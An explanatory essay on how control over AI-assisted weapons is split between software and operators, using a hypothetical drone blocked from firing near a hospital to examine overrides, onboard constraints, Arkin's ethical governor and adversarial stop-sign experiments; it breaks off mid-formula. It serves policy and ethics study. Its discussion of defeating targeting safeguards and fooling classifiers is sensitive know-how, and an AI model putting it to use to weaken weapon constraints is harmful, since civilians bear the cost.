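# Manual override of AI-controlled weapons: dividing control between the machine and its operator

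## AI-controlled weapons and the people who operate them

An AI-controlled weapon uses software to do some of the work a soldier would otherwise do, such as searching for targets, telling a tank from a bus, flying the weapon to its target or choosing when to fire. Missiles have steered themselves for decades. Newer drones add software that recognises objects in camera images, so they may hit a specific target that no person chose. Most of these weapons still have an operator who launches them, watches them or sends them orders, often from far away.

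Software can also prevent a weapon from firing. For instance, if an engineer marks a forbidden area on the weapon's map, the weapon will not fire into it. A manual override is a human command that takes precedence over the software. It can stop a shot, and on some designs it could also force one.

### How US policy sorts weapons

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, as the US Congressional Research Service points out in a primer that USNI News republished. The United States has written definitions for its own forces, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. (The wording may change: Senator Gallego (2026) cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that orders an update.)

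The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is. Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target at the end, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

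The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". It treats the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as a subtype rather than an intermediate category. Supervised systems are designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs.

The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time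 the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the commander has still selected the targets if the drones then hunt the tanks one by one.

The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current edition drops the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 edition. The deletion alone does not allow a machine to be an operator, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

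### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle from spotting a target to striking it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined the terms. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "in the loop" to the directive's term "semi-autonomous", "on the loop" to "supervised", and "out of the loop" to autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

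Tan discusses three loitering munitions, small flying bombs that can circle over an area before they strike, with different degrees of human control. The American Switchblade 600 has a human in the loop because an operator pilots it until its final dive. The Altius, also American, is marketed as an on-the-loop weapon. The Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars and dives on one that it detects, is arguably autonomous, with the human out of the loop after launch.

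The Altius is hard to classify because crews reportedly operate it with a human in the loop, however it is marketed. The label therefore depends at least as much on how people use a weapon as on how it was built. The directive allows for this by requiring a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes to go through the review for autonomous weapons, with some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems. Human Rights Watch (2013) shifted the label in the other direction, counting some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because it judged the supervision too limited to make a difference.

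An essay in the magazine Providence makes the more basic complaint that people who use the phrase "in the loop" rarely say which loop they mean. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out the best course to hit it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop covers the whole attack, but not if it covers only the last part of the missile's flight.

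US policy guarantees a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, according to the same essay, although officials often reassure audiences that there will always be one. For all other weapons, Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. Tan reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's setting.

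### The steps of an attack

The way out of the confusion is to stop asking about the loop as a whole and to take an attack apart. Seven steps are enough for the purpose:

- Find: a sensor picks up an object.
- Identify: someone or something works out what the object is.
- Select: it becomes the target.
- Authorise: a person with the right to do so approves the attack.
- Steer: the weapon moves and aims.
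- Fire: the weapon releases its munition or, if it is itself the munition, commits to the strike.
- Abort: the attack ends early.

Steering and firing can happen in either order. An AMRAAM steers itself after the pilot fires it, while a drone that carries missiles has to steer into position before firing. The attack can be aborted at almost any point until the weapon can no longer be recalled.

Control authority is the power to decide what the weapon does at a given moment and to prevail when the human's command and the software's output conflict. Who holds it can differ from step to step. With the AMRAAM, the pilot holds it for selecting the target and firing, and the missile's software holds it for the last stretch of steering. Authority can also change hands in the middle of a step. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres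 of the approach, though a pilot may have been steering until then, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

The official categories leave much unsettled because they depend almost entirely on the third step. Two weapons can both count as semi-autonomous even if an operator flies one by hand and only clicks on a target for the other. The categories also do not specify what happens when an operator selects a target, authorises the attack and sends the command to fire, but the weapon does not fire.

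### Onboard constraints

A weapon may hold fire in that way because of an onboard constraint, which is a condition that the weapon's own hardware or software checks before allowing an action such as firing. Examples include the forbidden area on the map and a time limit after which the weapon shuts itself down.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) include such constraints in a wider scheme in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They see the core problem with autonomous weapons as the fact that the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. They recommend combining three types of control. The first type limits the kinds of target the weapon may attack and where and when it may operate,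 and provides a way to deactivate it. The second controls the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The third is human supervision, with the ability to step in.

Most onboard constraints belong to the first type, and an operator who overrides one is exercising the third. The scheme treats the types as complementary, and they usually are, since a person watching the screen can catch what a map leaves out. But the first and third types conflict when an operator overrides a constraint in order to fire.

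Directive 3000.09 contains a similar tension. It requires weapons to complete an attack within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator. This works well when the commander and the operator want the same thing, but the operator may want to shoot in the afternoon outside the area the commander drew that morning.

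### A patrol drone and a hospital

Later sections return to the following invented case. An armed drone patrols the edge of a town while its operator watches through the drone's camera from a console 800 km away. Before take-off, the unit's planners loaded a map with a protected zone around a hospital. Each time the operator orders a shot, the software calculates where the munition will land and blocks the release if that point is inside the zone marked on the map.

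| Step | What happens on the patrol drone | Who holds control authority |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software scans the camera images for vehicles and people | Software |
| Identify | Software suggests a label, which the operator accepts or corrects | Operator |
| Select | The operator marks one object as the target | Operator |
| Authorise | The operator approves the attack, within orders from above | Operator |
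| Steer | An autopilot flies the drone, and the operator can take the controls | Software, until the operator takes over |
| Fire | The operator sends the command, and software checks the zone | Operator outside the zone; inside it, the point at issue |
| Abort | The operator can cancel until the munition leaves the drone | Operator |

The operator sees what looks like a mortar crew setting up in the hospital car park, marks the mortar as the target and orders a shot. The software blocks the shot because the aim point lies inside the protected zone.

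Under the directive's definitions, this drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. A person selects every target, so there is a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, but the software makes the final decision on this one shot. A debate about whether machines should choose whom to kill does not address this case, because a person has chosen the target and the software is blocking the shot.

On one view, the drone is a tool, much as the roboticist Ronald Arkin defines a robot as an extension of the soldier, and it should fire when the person responsible for it gives the order. The operator can see the mortar, while the map is hours old and has no information about mortars. On the opposite view, the drone should hold fire, because the planners drew the zone for situations like this one, when somebody under pressure sees a good reason to shoot at a hospital. The operator could also be wrong, since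 the mortar crew might be two porters with a stretcher frame. And if an operator can lift the zone whenever it gets in the way, it is hard to see what protection it gives.

Both views depend on the order coming from the operator, but the drone receives only a radio message and cannot directly verify who sent it. To take effect, an order must pass through the whole override path, which here consists of the operator, any second person whose consent the rules require, the codes that mark the order as genuine, the radio link, the drone's receiver and the software that lifts the block. An intruder who gains control of this path could fire into the hospital grounds, a risk the designers can avoid by building no way to lift the block. They therefore have to weigh how often an honest operator will be right when the map is wrong against how often the path will carry an order that nobody should obey.

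### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but American policy does not prohibit them. They are attractive partly because they could keep working where communications fail, which is also where an operator would find it hardest to override them.

Armed forces are reorganising around such systems. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for drone programmes now scattered across the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to The National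 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command was still only a proposal in the autumn, and parts of the plan may need legislation. The plans to buy weapons are more definite. The same article describes Army guidance of 1 October that speeds up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other systems, by fiscal year 2028.

No treaty is likely to settle the matter before then. Mother Jones reports that talks in Geneva among more than 120 countries ended in November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on proposals, which may be non-binding. Meanwhile, the engineers who write these weapons' fire-control software and the officers who set its requirements have to decide how it should respond to an order like the one in the hospital car park.

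## Taking the controls versus lifting the constraints

The view that the patrol drone is a tool, and should fire into the hospital car park when its operator orders it to, draws on a definition from an opinion survey. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), Georgia Institute of Technology roboticists Moshkina and Arkin asked people how far they would accept three kinds of combatant: a human soldier, a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot. An extension takes its orders directly from a human, especially on whether to use lethal force. An autonomous robot needs no direct human involvement once it has a mission, and can use lethal force without anyone authorising the shot.

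A weapon is an extension if a person makes the decision to use force, regardless of who or what steers it. A drone on autopilot is therefore an extension as long as a person orders each shot. A remote extension is one whose operator is far away, as the patrol drone's is.

Respondents to Moshkina and Arkin's survey accepted an extension more readily than an autonomous robot. Of the 430 people whose answers were usable, 85% on average accepted a human soldier in roles such as sentry duty and direct combat, 73% accepted an extension and 51% an autonomous robot. For taking human life, the figures fell to 68%, 56% and 33%. The sample was far from representative, since people volunteered and more than half had done robotics research. Each question also concerned one fixed type of combatant, so the answers do not show how people would judge a robot that changes from one type to another during a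 mission.

### The claim that an override changes the weapon's status

Arkin later argued that an override produces such a change. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan proposed an autonomous weapon whose software stores the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement as constraints, and blocks any shot that would break them. They borrowed the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that a soldier or statesman might override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", but would still carry the guilt for it. In their design, only humans can make such an exception, after warnings and with a second person's consent. Once they do, in the paper's view, the weapon stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the warfighter, and the operators "must accept all responsibility for their actions".

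This claim takes up a single sentence of the paper. Spelled out, the reasoning needs something like these steps:

1. A robot is an extension when a human has direct authority over its use of force, and autonomous when it can use force without direct human authorisation.
2. A person who overrides a constraint so that the weapon can fire takes direct authority over its use of force.
3. The override therefore turns an autonomous robot into an extension.
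4. Whoever directs an extension is responsible for everything it does.
5. The operator who overrides must therefore accept all responsibility.

The opening definitions can overlap. "Extension" describes who is in charge at a given moment, while "autonomous" describes what the machine can do, and a robot that can choose its own targets keeps that ability when someone gives it an order. US policy classifies weapons by ability. As Deptula notes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a weapon that its operators can override still counts as autonomous, so using the override would not change its class. This weakens the argument only slightly, because Arkin and colleagues want to know who is responsible for a particular shot, and for that purpose it is reasonable to look at who was in charge when the weapon fired.

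The word "all" in the conclusion is harder to defend. In the survey, 89% of respondents held the soldier in control significantly or very significantly responsible for an extension's lethal mistakes, but 68% said the same of senior officers and about 40% of the robot's designer. These figures measure opinion, not legal liability. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided, so everyone involved could in theory bear all of it. An operator could then accept all responsibility without reducing that of the officer who agreed to the override. But the claim would no longer clear anyone else, which is much of its appeal to the others involved.

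The real trouble is in step 2, which treats overriding a constraint as the same thing as taking charge of the weapon.

### Handover and waiver

A handover passes steering, aiming or firing from the machine to the human or back. A waiver lifts an onboard constraint, regardless of who is steering. An operator can do either without the other, as the patrol drone example shows. In the table below, the rows show who is steering and the columns show the state of the zone around the hospital.

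| | Protected zone in force | Protected zone waived |
|---|---|---|
| Software steers | The autopilot flies the patrol. The operator orders a shot at the mortar, and the software blocks it. | The autopilot keeps flying and holds the drone in position. The operator orders the same shot, and the drone fires. |
| Operator steers | The operator flies lower for a better look, aims by hand and orders a shot. The software still blocks it. | The operator flies the drone, aims by hand and fires into the car park. |

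The operator has good reasons to take the controls while the protected zone around the hospital stays in force. From the autopilot's usual height, two people with a tube could be a mortar crew or porters with part of a stretcher, and flying lower may show which. If taking the controls also switched off the zone, an operator who only wanted a closer look would remove the hospital's protection. Nothing would then stop a shot at a target across the road from landing in the hospital grounds if the aim drifted a few metres.

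Lifting the zone while the autopilot keeps flying can also make sense. An operator who has already confirmed the mortar may want the steadiest possible shot, and an onboard autopilot can correct for a gust sooner than a person at the far end of a radio link. Control doesn't change hands in this case, because the operator chooses the target and orders the shot both before and after the waiver.

This case counts against the status-change claim because the patrol drone was a remote extension all along. A human had authority over each use of force even while the zone was in place, so the waiver did not convert an autonomous robot into an extension. Arkin and colleagues might answer that this authority was not really direct while software could block the shot. But then the drone would stop being an extension whenever the operator's aim moved from the road across the zone's boundary. It seems simpler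 to accept that a weapon can be an extension of a person and still have limits.

The opposite problem arises with a more autonomous version of the drone. Suppose the software can also choose targets and fire by itself, and the operator lifts the zone at 14:00 because of the mortar. The crew drives away before the drone has a clear shot. At 14:20 the software classifies a stretcher frame as a second mortar and fires at it. The override made that shot possible, but no person chose the target or ordered the attack. By Moshkina and Arkin's definitions, the drone was therefore acting as an autonomous robot with fewer constraints than before, not as an extension.

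Arkin and colleagues describe an operator who commands the system to fire, but the override in their design changes a permission in the software. A command to fire at a particular mortar covers one attack, while a permission to fire leaves open who picks the target, and when, unless the designers tie it to a particular target.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Arkin and colleagues separate taking the controls from lifting the constraints. They want the software to keep checking the constraints even when the operator is in direct control, and to show a warning before a shot that would break one. They add that their advisory software might also suit remotely operated robots. A companion paper, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes an "ethical governor" that checks the constraints. When the governor intervenes, it notifies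 another part of the system, which has to work out a new plan. If checking and planning are separate in this way, a human can take over from the planner and leave the checker running.

### Whether a tool should do what its user wills

Some designers might accept all this and still want the constraints to lapse when a human takes over. The person with direct authority over a weapon has to answer for what it does, and a block replaces their judgement with that of an absent planner. If the mortar in the car park then kills people in the town, the operator has to live with that after losing the means to prevent it. On this argument, the person responsible for a weapon should control it, and a tool should do what its user wants.

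The argument gets some support from Bellaby, who describes an autonomous weapon as an object of its operator's will. A soldier can refuse an order, and should refuse an unjustified one, but a machine cannot refuse in the same sense because its limits are built into it. When the patrol drone holds fire, it does so because its software has found that a point on a map lies inside a boundary, not because it has judged the order wrong.

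But many tools have limits that hold against the user's wishes. A microwave oven does not run with its door open. On many bombers of the Second World War, a cut-out stopped the turret guns when the gunner swung them across the aircraft's own tail. The gunner aimed and fired by hand, and nobody would say that the cut-out made the turret autonomous. The turret belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table.

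The turret comparison is slightly too favorable, because no gunner wants to shoot his own plane's tail. The cut-out only prevented mistakes, whereas the hospital zone may block a shot that the operator has thought about and still wants to take. An alcohol interlock is a closer comparison. It stops a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, mainly to protect other people, even when the driver wants to drive. The car is still a tool under the driver's control.

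The reply shows only that a tool can have limits its user cannot switch off, so the fact that the operator is in control does not by itself mean the constraints should lapse. Whether the hospital zone is a good limit depends on how often it is right. Moshkina and Arkin's respondents leaned towards limits in general, as 59% agreed that a robot could appropriately refuse an unethical order from a human and 25% disagreed. However, their question stipulated that the order was unethical, and in the car park the operator and the planners would disagree about whether it was.

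The tool argument also assumes that a weapon has one user. The planners who drew the zone were using the drone too, in that they decided in advance what it should do that day. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether people can authorise a weapon's later actions through a kind of contract made beforehand, for operations too fast or too slow for anyone to supervise in real time. If people can authorise an attack this way, they can presumably rule one out too. The blocked shot then looks more like a disagreement between two users, the planners and the operator, than like a tool failing to do what its user wants.

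### Extending the will and offloading it

The philosopher Nathan Wood goes furthest in treating decisions made beforehand as a form of control. In the paper *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), he argues that even weapons nobody can guide or recall after launch can extend the will of the person who deploys them. His example is an office thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F in the morning and it adjusts the heating all day. The resulting temperature is that person's doing, even if they cannot touch the dial again until the next day. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and finds the room too cold, the person who set the thermostat has been forgetful but has not lost control of it.

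A deployer can limit what a weapon does by choosing one with a short range or a small warhead, confining it to an area and a period, and specifying what its sensors must detect before it attacks. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent deployer would keep it away from building sites, or send it at night when the bulldozers are parked. Each restriction removes some possible outcomes and leaves those closer to what the deployer wants. Following the philosopher Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop.

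Wood calls such weapons will-extending systems. He contrasts them with will-offloading systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets to an analyst. A person still approves every strike, but Wood holds that someone who simply defers to the recommendation is not exercising meaningful control. He does not think all such software has this effect, since design and training make a great difference.

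Wood's account, applied to the override, almost reverses Arkin and colleagues' claim that a weapon becomes an extension of a human when somebody lifts its constraints. For Wood, the constraints are a large part of what makes the weapon an extension, because they narrow the range of things it might do. Lifting one widens that range and so weakens the control of whoever set it. An operator who lifts the zone constraint for one shot at one mortar makes up for this by choosing the aim point personally, but one who then leaves the software to find targets does not replace the lost control.

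The account also shows why having a human at the controls proves little about who decided to attack. Suppose the patrol drone's software labels an object in a hospital car park "mortar", and a tired operator accepts the label, takes the stick, lifts the zone and fires. A person has done everything the bottom-right cell of the table requires. But if the operator would have done the same for any object with that label, the decision to attack came from the classifier.

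Bellaby would disagree with Wood's conclusion, though both think these weapons have no will of their own. He expects designers to rely on machine learning to handle situations nobody foresaw. The people in charge then remain fully responsible for decisions they could neither directly control nor reasonably predict, which he thinks is a reason not to use such weapons. Wood accepts that the deployer must be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. So their disagreement is largely about whether a deployer can predict well enough what a given weapon will do. The answer is likely yes for a missile searching for ships in open sea, but much less certain for a drone over a town.

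Wood describes his treatment of the distinction as a brief first look, and he assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith. His examples tend to involve one person with one purpose. They show how the drone can carry out the planners' will or the operator's, but not whose will should prevail when they disagree about the car park.

### Cases that divide a single step

Real weapons divide steering between the software and the operator more finely than the table, which assigns it entirely to one or the other. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control AI weapons.

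US policy allows software to time the shot at a target the operator has selected, even on a semi-autonomous weapon. For example, the operator of the patrol drone might mark a mortar on open ground and approve the attack, and the software might then wait three seconds for the drone to level out before releasing the munition. In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin ties autonomy to attacking a target "without human initiation nor confirmation", and mentions the choice of target and the command to attack separately. In this example a human supplies both, so the drone is a remote extension of the operator, and the software determines only exactly when the munition is released.

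If the software can wait twenty minutes before firing, the formal division of labour is the same, but the scene may have changed since the operator approved the attack. The mortar crew may have left and a family may be standing in the same place. The operator retains authority over the attack during that time only if they keep watching and can still cancel. The software also has to repeat its check on the protected zone at release, because the drone may have moved since approval. A waiver granted for an immediate shot should not still be in effect twenty minutes later.

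In the other mixed case, a human steers while the machine stabilises the drone. The operator pushes the stick forward, and the flight computer calculates how fast each motor has to turn, correcting for wind many times a second. The computer makes nearly all of the adjustments, but the operator decides where the drone goes and what it attacks, so this is still a remote extension. Wood makes a similar point about artillery, where stabilisers took over some of the recalibration that crews used to do by hand.

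Stabilisation does not lift any constraint, and it can enforce one. For example, the flight computer can keep the drone above a minimum height while the operator is steering, however hard they push the stick. Some aim assistance only makes the shot more accurate, such as software that holds the camera steady on the point the operator chose. But software that pulls the aim towards the nearest object it has labelled as a vehicle can change what the munition hits, even though the operator is still steering.

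## Which constraints a weapon can enforce, and how firmly

A weapon can keep enforcing a constraint while an operator steers only if it can check that constraint, and some constraints are much easier to check than others. The patrol drone can compare an aim point with a map. Telling a mortar crew from two porters with a stretcher frame is harder, and deciding whether destroying the mortar justifies the likely harm to patients is harder still. It therefore helps to sort constraints by what the weapon has to determine.

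### Its own state

Warships carry firing cut-outs much like those on the bomber turrets. A cut-out tracks where the gun points and breaks the firing circuit whenever a shot would endanger the crew or damage the ship. It does not restrict the gun's movement, according to *System Alignment*, a US Navy training text, so a gunner can follow a target across the ship's own mast, but the gun will not fire while it points at the mast.

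This check needs almost no information about the outside world, yet ships have fired into their own superstructures. The training text attributes every case to negligence. Either someone had cut or aligned the cams (the shaped parts that store the forbidden angles) incorrectly, or poor maintenance had disabled the mechanism. Crews are supposed to check the cams before each firing.

A cut-out also protects only its own ship, so it may still let a gun fire at a fishing boat. Naval Safety Command's *Afloat Negligent Discharges* reports that the US Navy's surface force reviewed three years of near misses and found at least nine cases in which crews fired larger weapons by accident or away from the designated safe bearing.

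### Its position

To respect a protected zone around a hospital, the drone needs the hospital's location and a prediction of where its munition will land. Comparing the two is simple geometry, so the errors come from the inputs. For example, the drone maker DJI based its no-fly zones around American airports on an international standard that did not always match the data of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In a war, the hospital may also have moved into a school since the planners drew the map.

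Designers can allow for a known error. If the estimated landing point may be off by 30 m, the software can block every aim point within 30 m of the zone. This protects the hospital but also blocks legitimate shots in a strip of ground around it. If an enemy disrupts satellite navigation, the possible error may grow to hundreds of metres, and the strip could cover half the town.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a weapon should lose permission to fire as soon as the evidence supporting that permission fails, and regain it slowly once a good signal returns. His reason is that an enemy who can disturb the evidence may also be able to make the signal look good for a few seconds. Recovery might require readings that stay consistent for a while, a second sensor that agrees, or new approval from the operator. Thermostats use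 a similar principle, called hysteresis, to avoid constantly switching the heating on and off around the set temperature.

One objection is that an enemy will then jam constantly to create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the failed evidence, so it could still navigate or keep watching the target. He does not specify how long recovery should take because he thinks the rule should vary by weapon and mission.

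### What it sees

Some protected things are not on any map, so the weapon has to recognise them. A red cross on a roof is probably the easiest case, since the emblem is meant to stand out. Surrender is harder to recognise. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* explains that the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, also covers soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They may have surrendered, or be wounded, sick or unconscious. A weapon could therefore label every soldier correctly and its attack could still be unlawful, because a soldier can stop being a legitimate target within a second, while wearing the same uniform. Wood (2025) reports the critics' objection that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues that show this.

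Published accuracy figures for either task are hard to find. Two experiments with road signs, which Galliott and Scholz (2018) compare in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, provide some indirect evidence. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues added markings that looked like ordinary wear to stop signs, and an image classifier misclassified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues repeated the test with software that first had to find the sign in the picture, and it identified every stop sign correctly. Lu's team thought the earlier result depended partly on hand-cropped images.

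Galliott and Scholz conclude that one set of markings is unlikely to fool a weapon from every angle, at every distance and in every light, though they want more research. But the experiments used stop signs, which are large, standard objects beside a road. They are weak evidence about how well a weapon would recognize a faded emblem through smoke, and even weaker evidence about how well it would recognize a man who has dropped his rifle.

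### Legal judgement

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate a blast radius and perhaps count the people inside it, but no sensor measures military advantage. *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of Scholz and Galliott's article, calls this kind of reasoning a hard problem.

A weapon can apply a rule that people wrote beforehand, such as a limit on expected civilian deaths. The weapon only compares an estimate with that limit. Whoever set the limit made the legal judgement, and may have had a different target in mind.

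### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's ethical governor is a single component designed to enforce constraints based on position, what the robot sees and proportionality. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it blocks any shot that fails its checks.

Each constraint is a record containing the rule in logical form, a plain-language explanation and a flag that shows whether the rule is active. For example, the rule on cultural property blocks a shot when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement are specific to each mission. The active flag can also record an operator's override, which in this design means switching off one rule.

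When the robot proposes a shot, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", meaning the area where the mission allows attacks. The robot must also be certain enough about what the target is, and people set that threshold before the mission.
2. It checks the forbidding constraints, which describe shots the robot must not take. A single match blocks the shot.
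3. It checks the obligating constraints, which describe what the mission requires the robot to attack, such as enemy convoys. At least one must match.
4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other harm. If even the best option does too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the shot.
5. If a shot passes, a variable called permission-to-fire becomes true. If not, the robot holds fire, and the governor reports which constraint caused the block.

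Leaving out the search in step 4, and writing F for a forbidding constraint that matches and O for an obligating one, the rule is:

permission-to-fire = (not F₁ and not F₂ and … not Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … Oₘ)

A single forbidding constraint stops the robot from firing, however many constraints oblige it to fire, and a robot with no obligating constraints never fires. Arkin and colleagues wanted this because they think a robot should use lethal force only when its mission requires it. The operator reads and accepts each obligation before the mission, which makes it easier to establish later who authorised what. An override reverses the value of the variable that records whether the robot may fire.

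The prototype assesses proportionality with a table that combines a target's importance, rated from 1 to 5, with the expected collateral damage, rated as none, low, medium or high. A target of importance 2 justifies low damage at most, while a target of importance 5 justifies any amount. The designers call these values purely hypothetical, and a real force would have to choose its own. Most of the legal question lies in rating the target, and a human would still have to decide whether the mortar in the car park is a 2 or a 5.

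### The simulated tests

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. They programmed the aircraft to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. The scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the US military decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

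In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and found one from which a guided bomb would spare both. Anyone in the taxi might have died, but the table allowed low collateral damage for a target of importance 2.

These runs show that the logic works as its designers intended, but not how often a governor would be right in a real town. The simulation used invented weapon data and assumed that targets were identified accurately, which the designers acknowledge is a major assumption. If the patrol drone mistook a stretcher frame for a mortar, every later check would correctly apply its rules to a false identification.

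### A weapon that only declines

Galliott and Scholz think the governor is given too much to do. They propose a weapon whose only independent decision is whether to refuse a strike. People choose the target elsewhere and send it to the weapon. The weapon then checks for a short list of things it must not hit, including protected emblems, protected places and signs of surrender, and abandons the strike if it detects one. It does not decide what the mission requires or weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

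They call this "minimally-just" AI and place Arkin's governor at the "maximally-just" end of the same scale. They hope to prevent accidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses.

A weapon that can only call off an attack cannot start one nobody ordered. If it misses an emblem, it attacks as an ordinary weapon would have. If it detects one that isn't there, it wastes a legitimate shot, which can also lead to deaths. Galliott and Scholz worry that relying on more elaborate systems will weaken people's own judgement. The same could happen here if planners check targets less carefully because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

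Fighters might also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that the laws of war forbid this, and that analysts could expose a false emblem by checking with the Red Cross. They also limit the weapon's refusals to *unexpected* protected objects. If the people choosing the target have already accounted for the emblem, the weapon need not refuse.

This limit matters in the hospital car park, because the operator knew about the hospital and ordered the shot anyway. A weapon built to this rule might therefore fire at the mortar. The rule would protect a clinic that the planners had missed, but would do much less to stop an operator who has the right information and makes a bad decision. Neither version of the proposal reports any tests. In the conference version, Scholz and Galliott say only that the recognition problems range from easy to more difficult.

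### Degrees of enforcement

When a check finds a violation, the weapon can respond more or less firmly. The table shows how the patrol drone would respond at each level of firmness if its operator took the controls and tried to fire into the protected zone.

| Degree | What the drone does | What the operator must do to take the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Fires and records the violation | Nothing more |
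| Warn | Shows a warning and fires | Nothing more |
| Warn and require a second pull | Shows a warning and waits | Pull the trigger again |
| Modify | Carries out an altered command | The original shot is not available |
| Refuse | Holds fire | Obtain a waiver, if the design allows one |

Logging cannot save anyone in the car park, but it may influence an operator who knows that somebody will read the log. For this reason, Arkin and colleagues would send reports of overrides straight to military lawyers. A warning at least arrives before the munition lands, though on a drone that fires regardless of the warning, it may appear too late to change the operator's mind.

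For weapons under direct human control, Arkin and colleagues propose requiring a second trigger pull when a shot would break a constraint. The first pull displays a short message explaining the problem, and the weapon fires only on the second. The message can also include a notice that nothing in the mission requires the shot. This delays the shot by perhaps a second or two, but the operator cannot later claim not to have been warned about, for example, a hospital.

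Arkin and colleagues want two people to approve lifting a forbidding constraint, but they do not specify whether taking direct control needs the same approval. If it does not, one operator could take direct control and fire by pulling the trigger twice, without a second person's consent.

It is also unclear how much warnings change what people do. Arkin and colleagues tested a related program that shows operators their obligations before a mission. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the right rules in both scenarios. The team did not test whether people who see such advice follow the laws of war more closely, and left that to later experiments.

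### Modifying a command

Modification works best for commands that come in degrees, such as speed. Suppose the planners also draw a boundary that the patrol drone itself must not cross, perhaps because rescue helicopters use the airspace beyond it. The flight software could limit the drone's speed towards the boundary to 0.5 per second times the remaining distance:

maximum speed = 0.5 × distance

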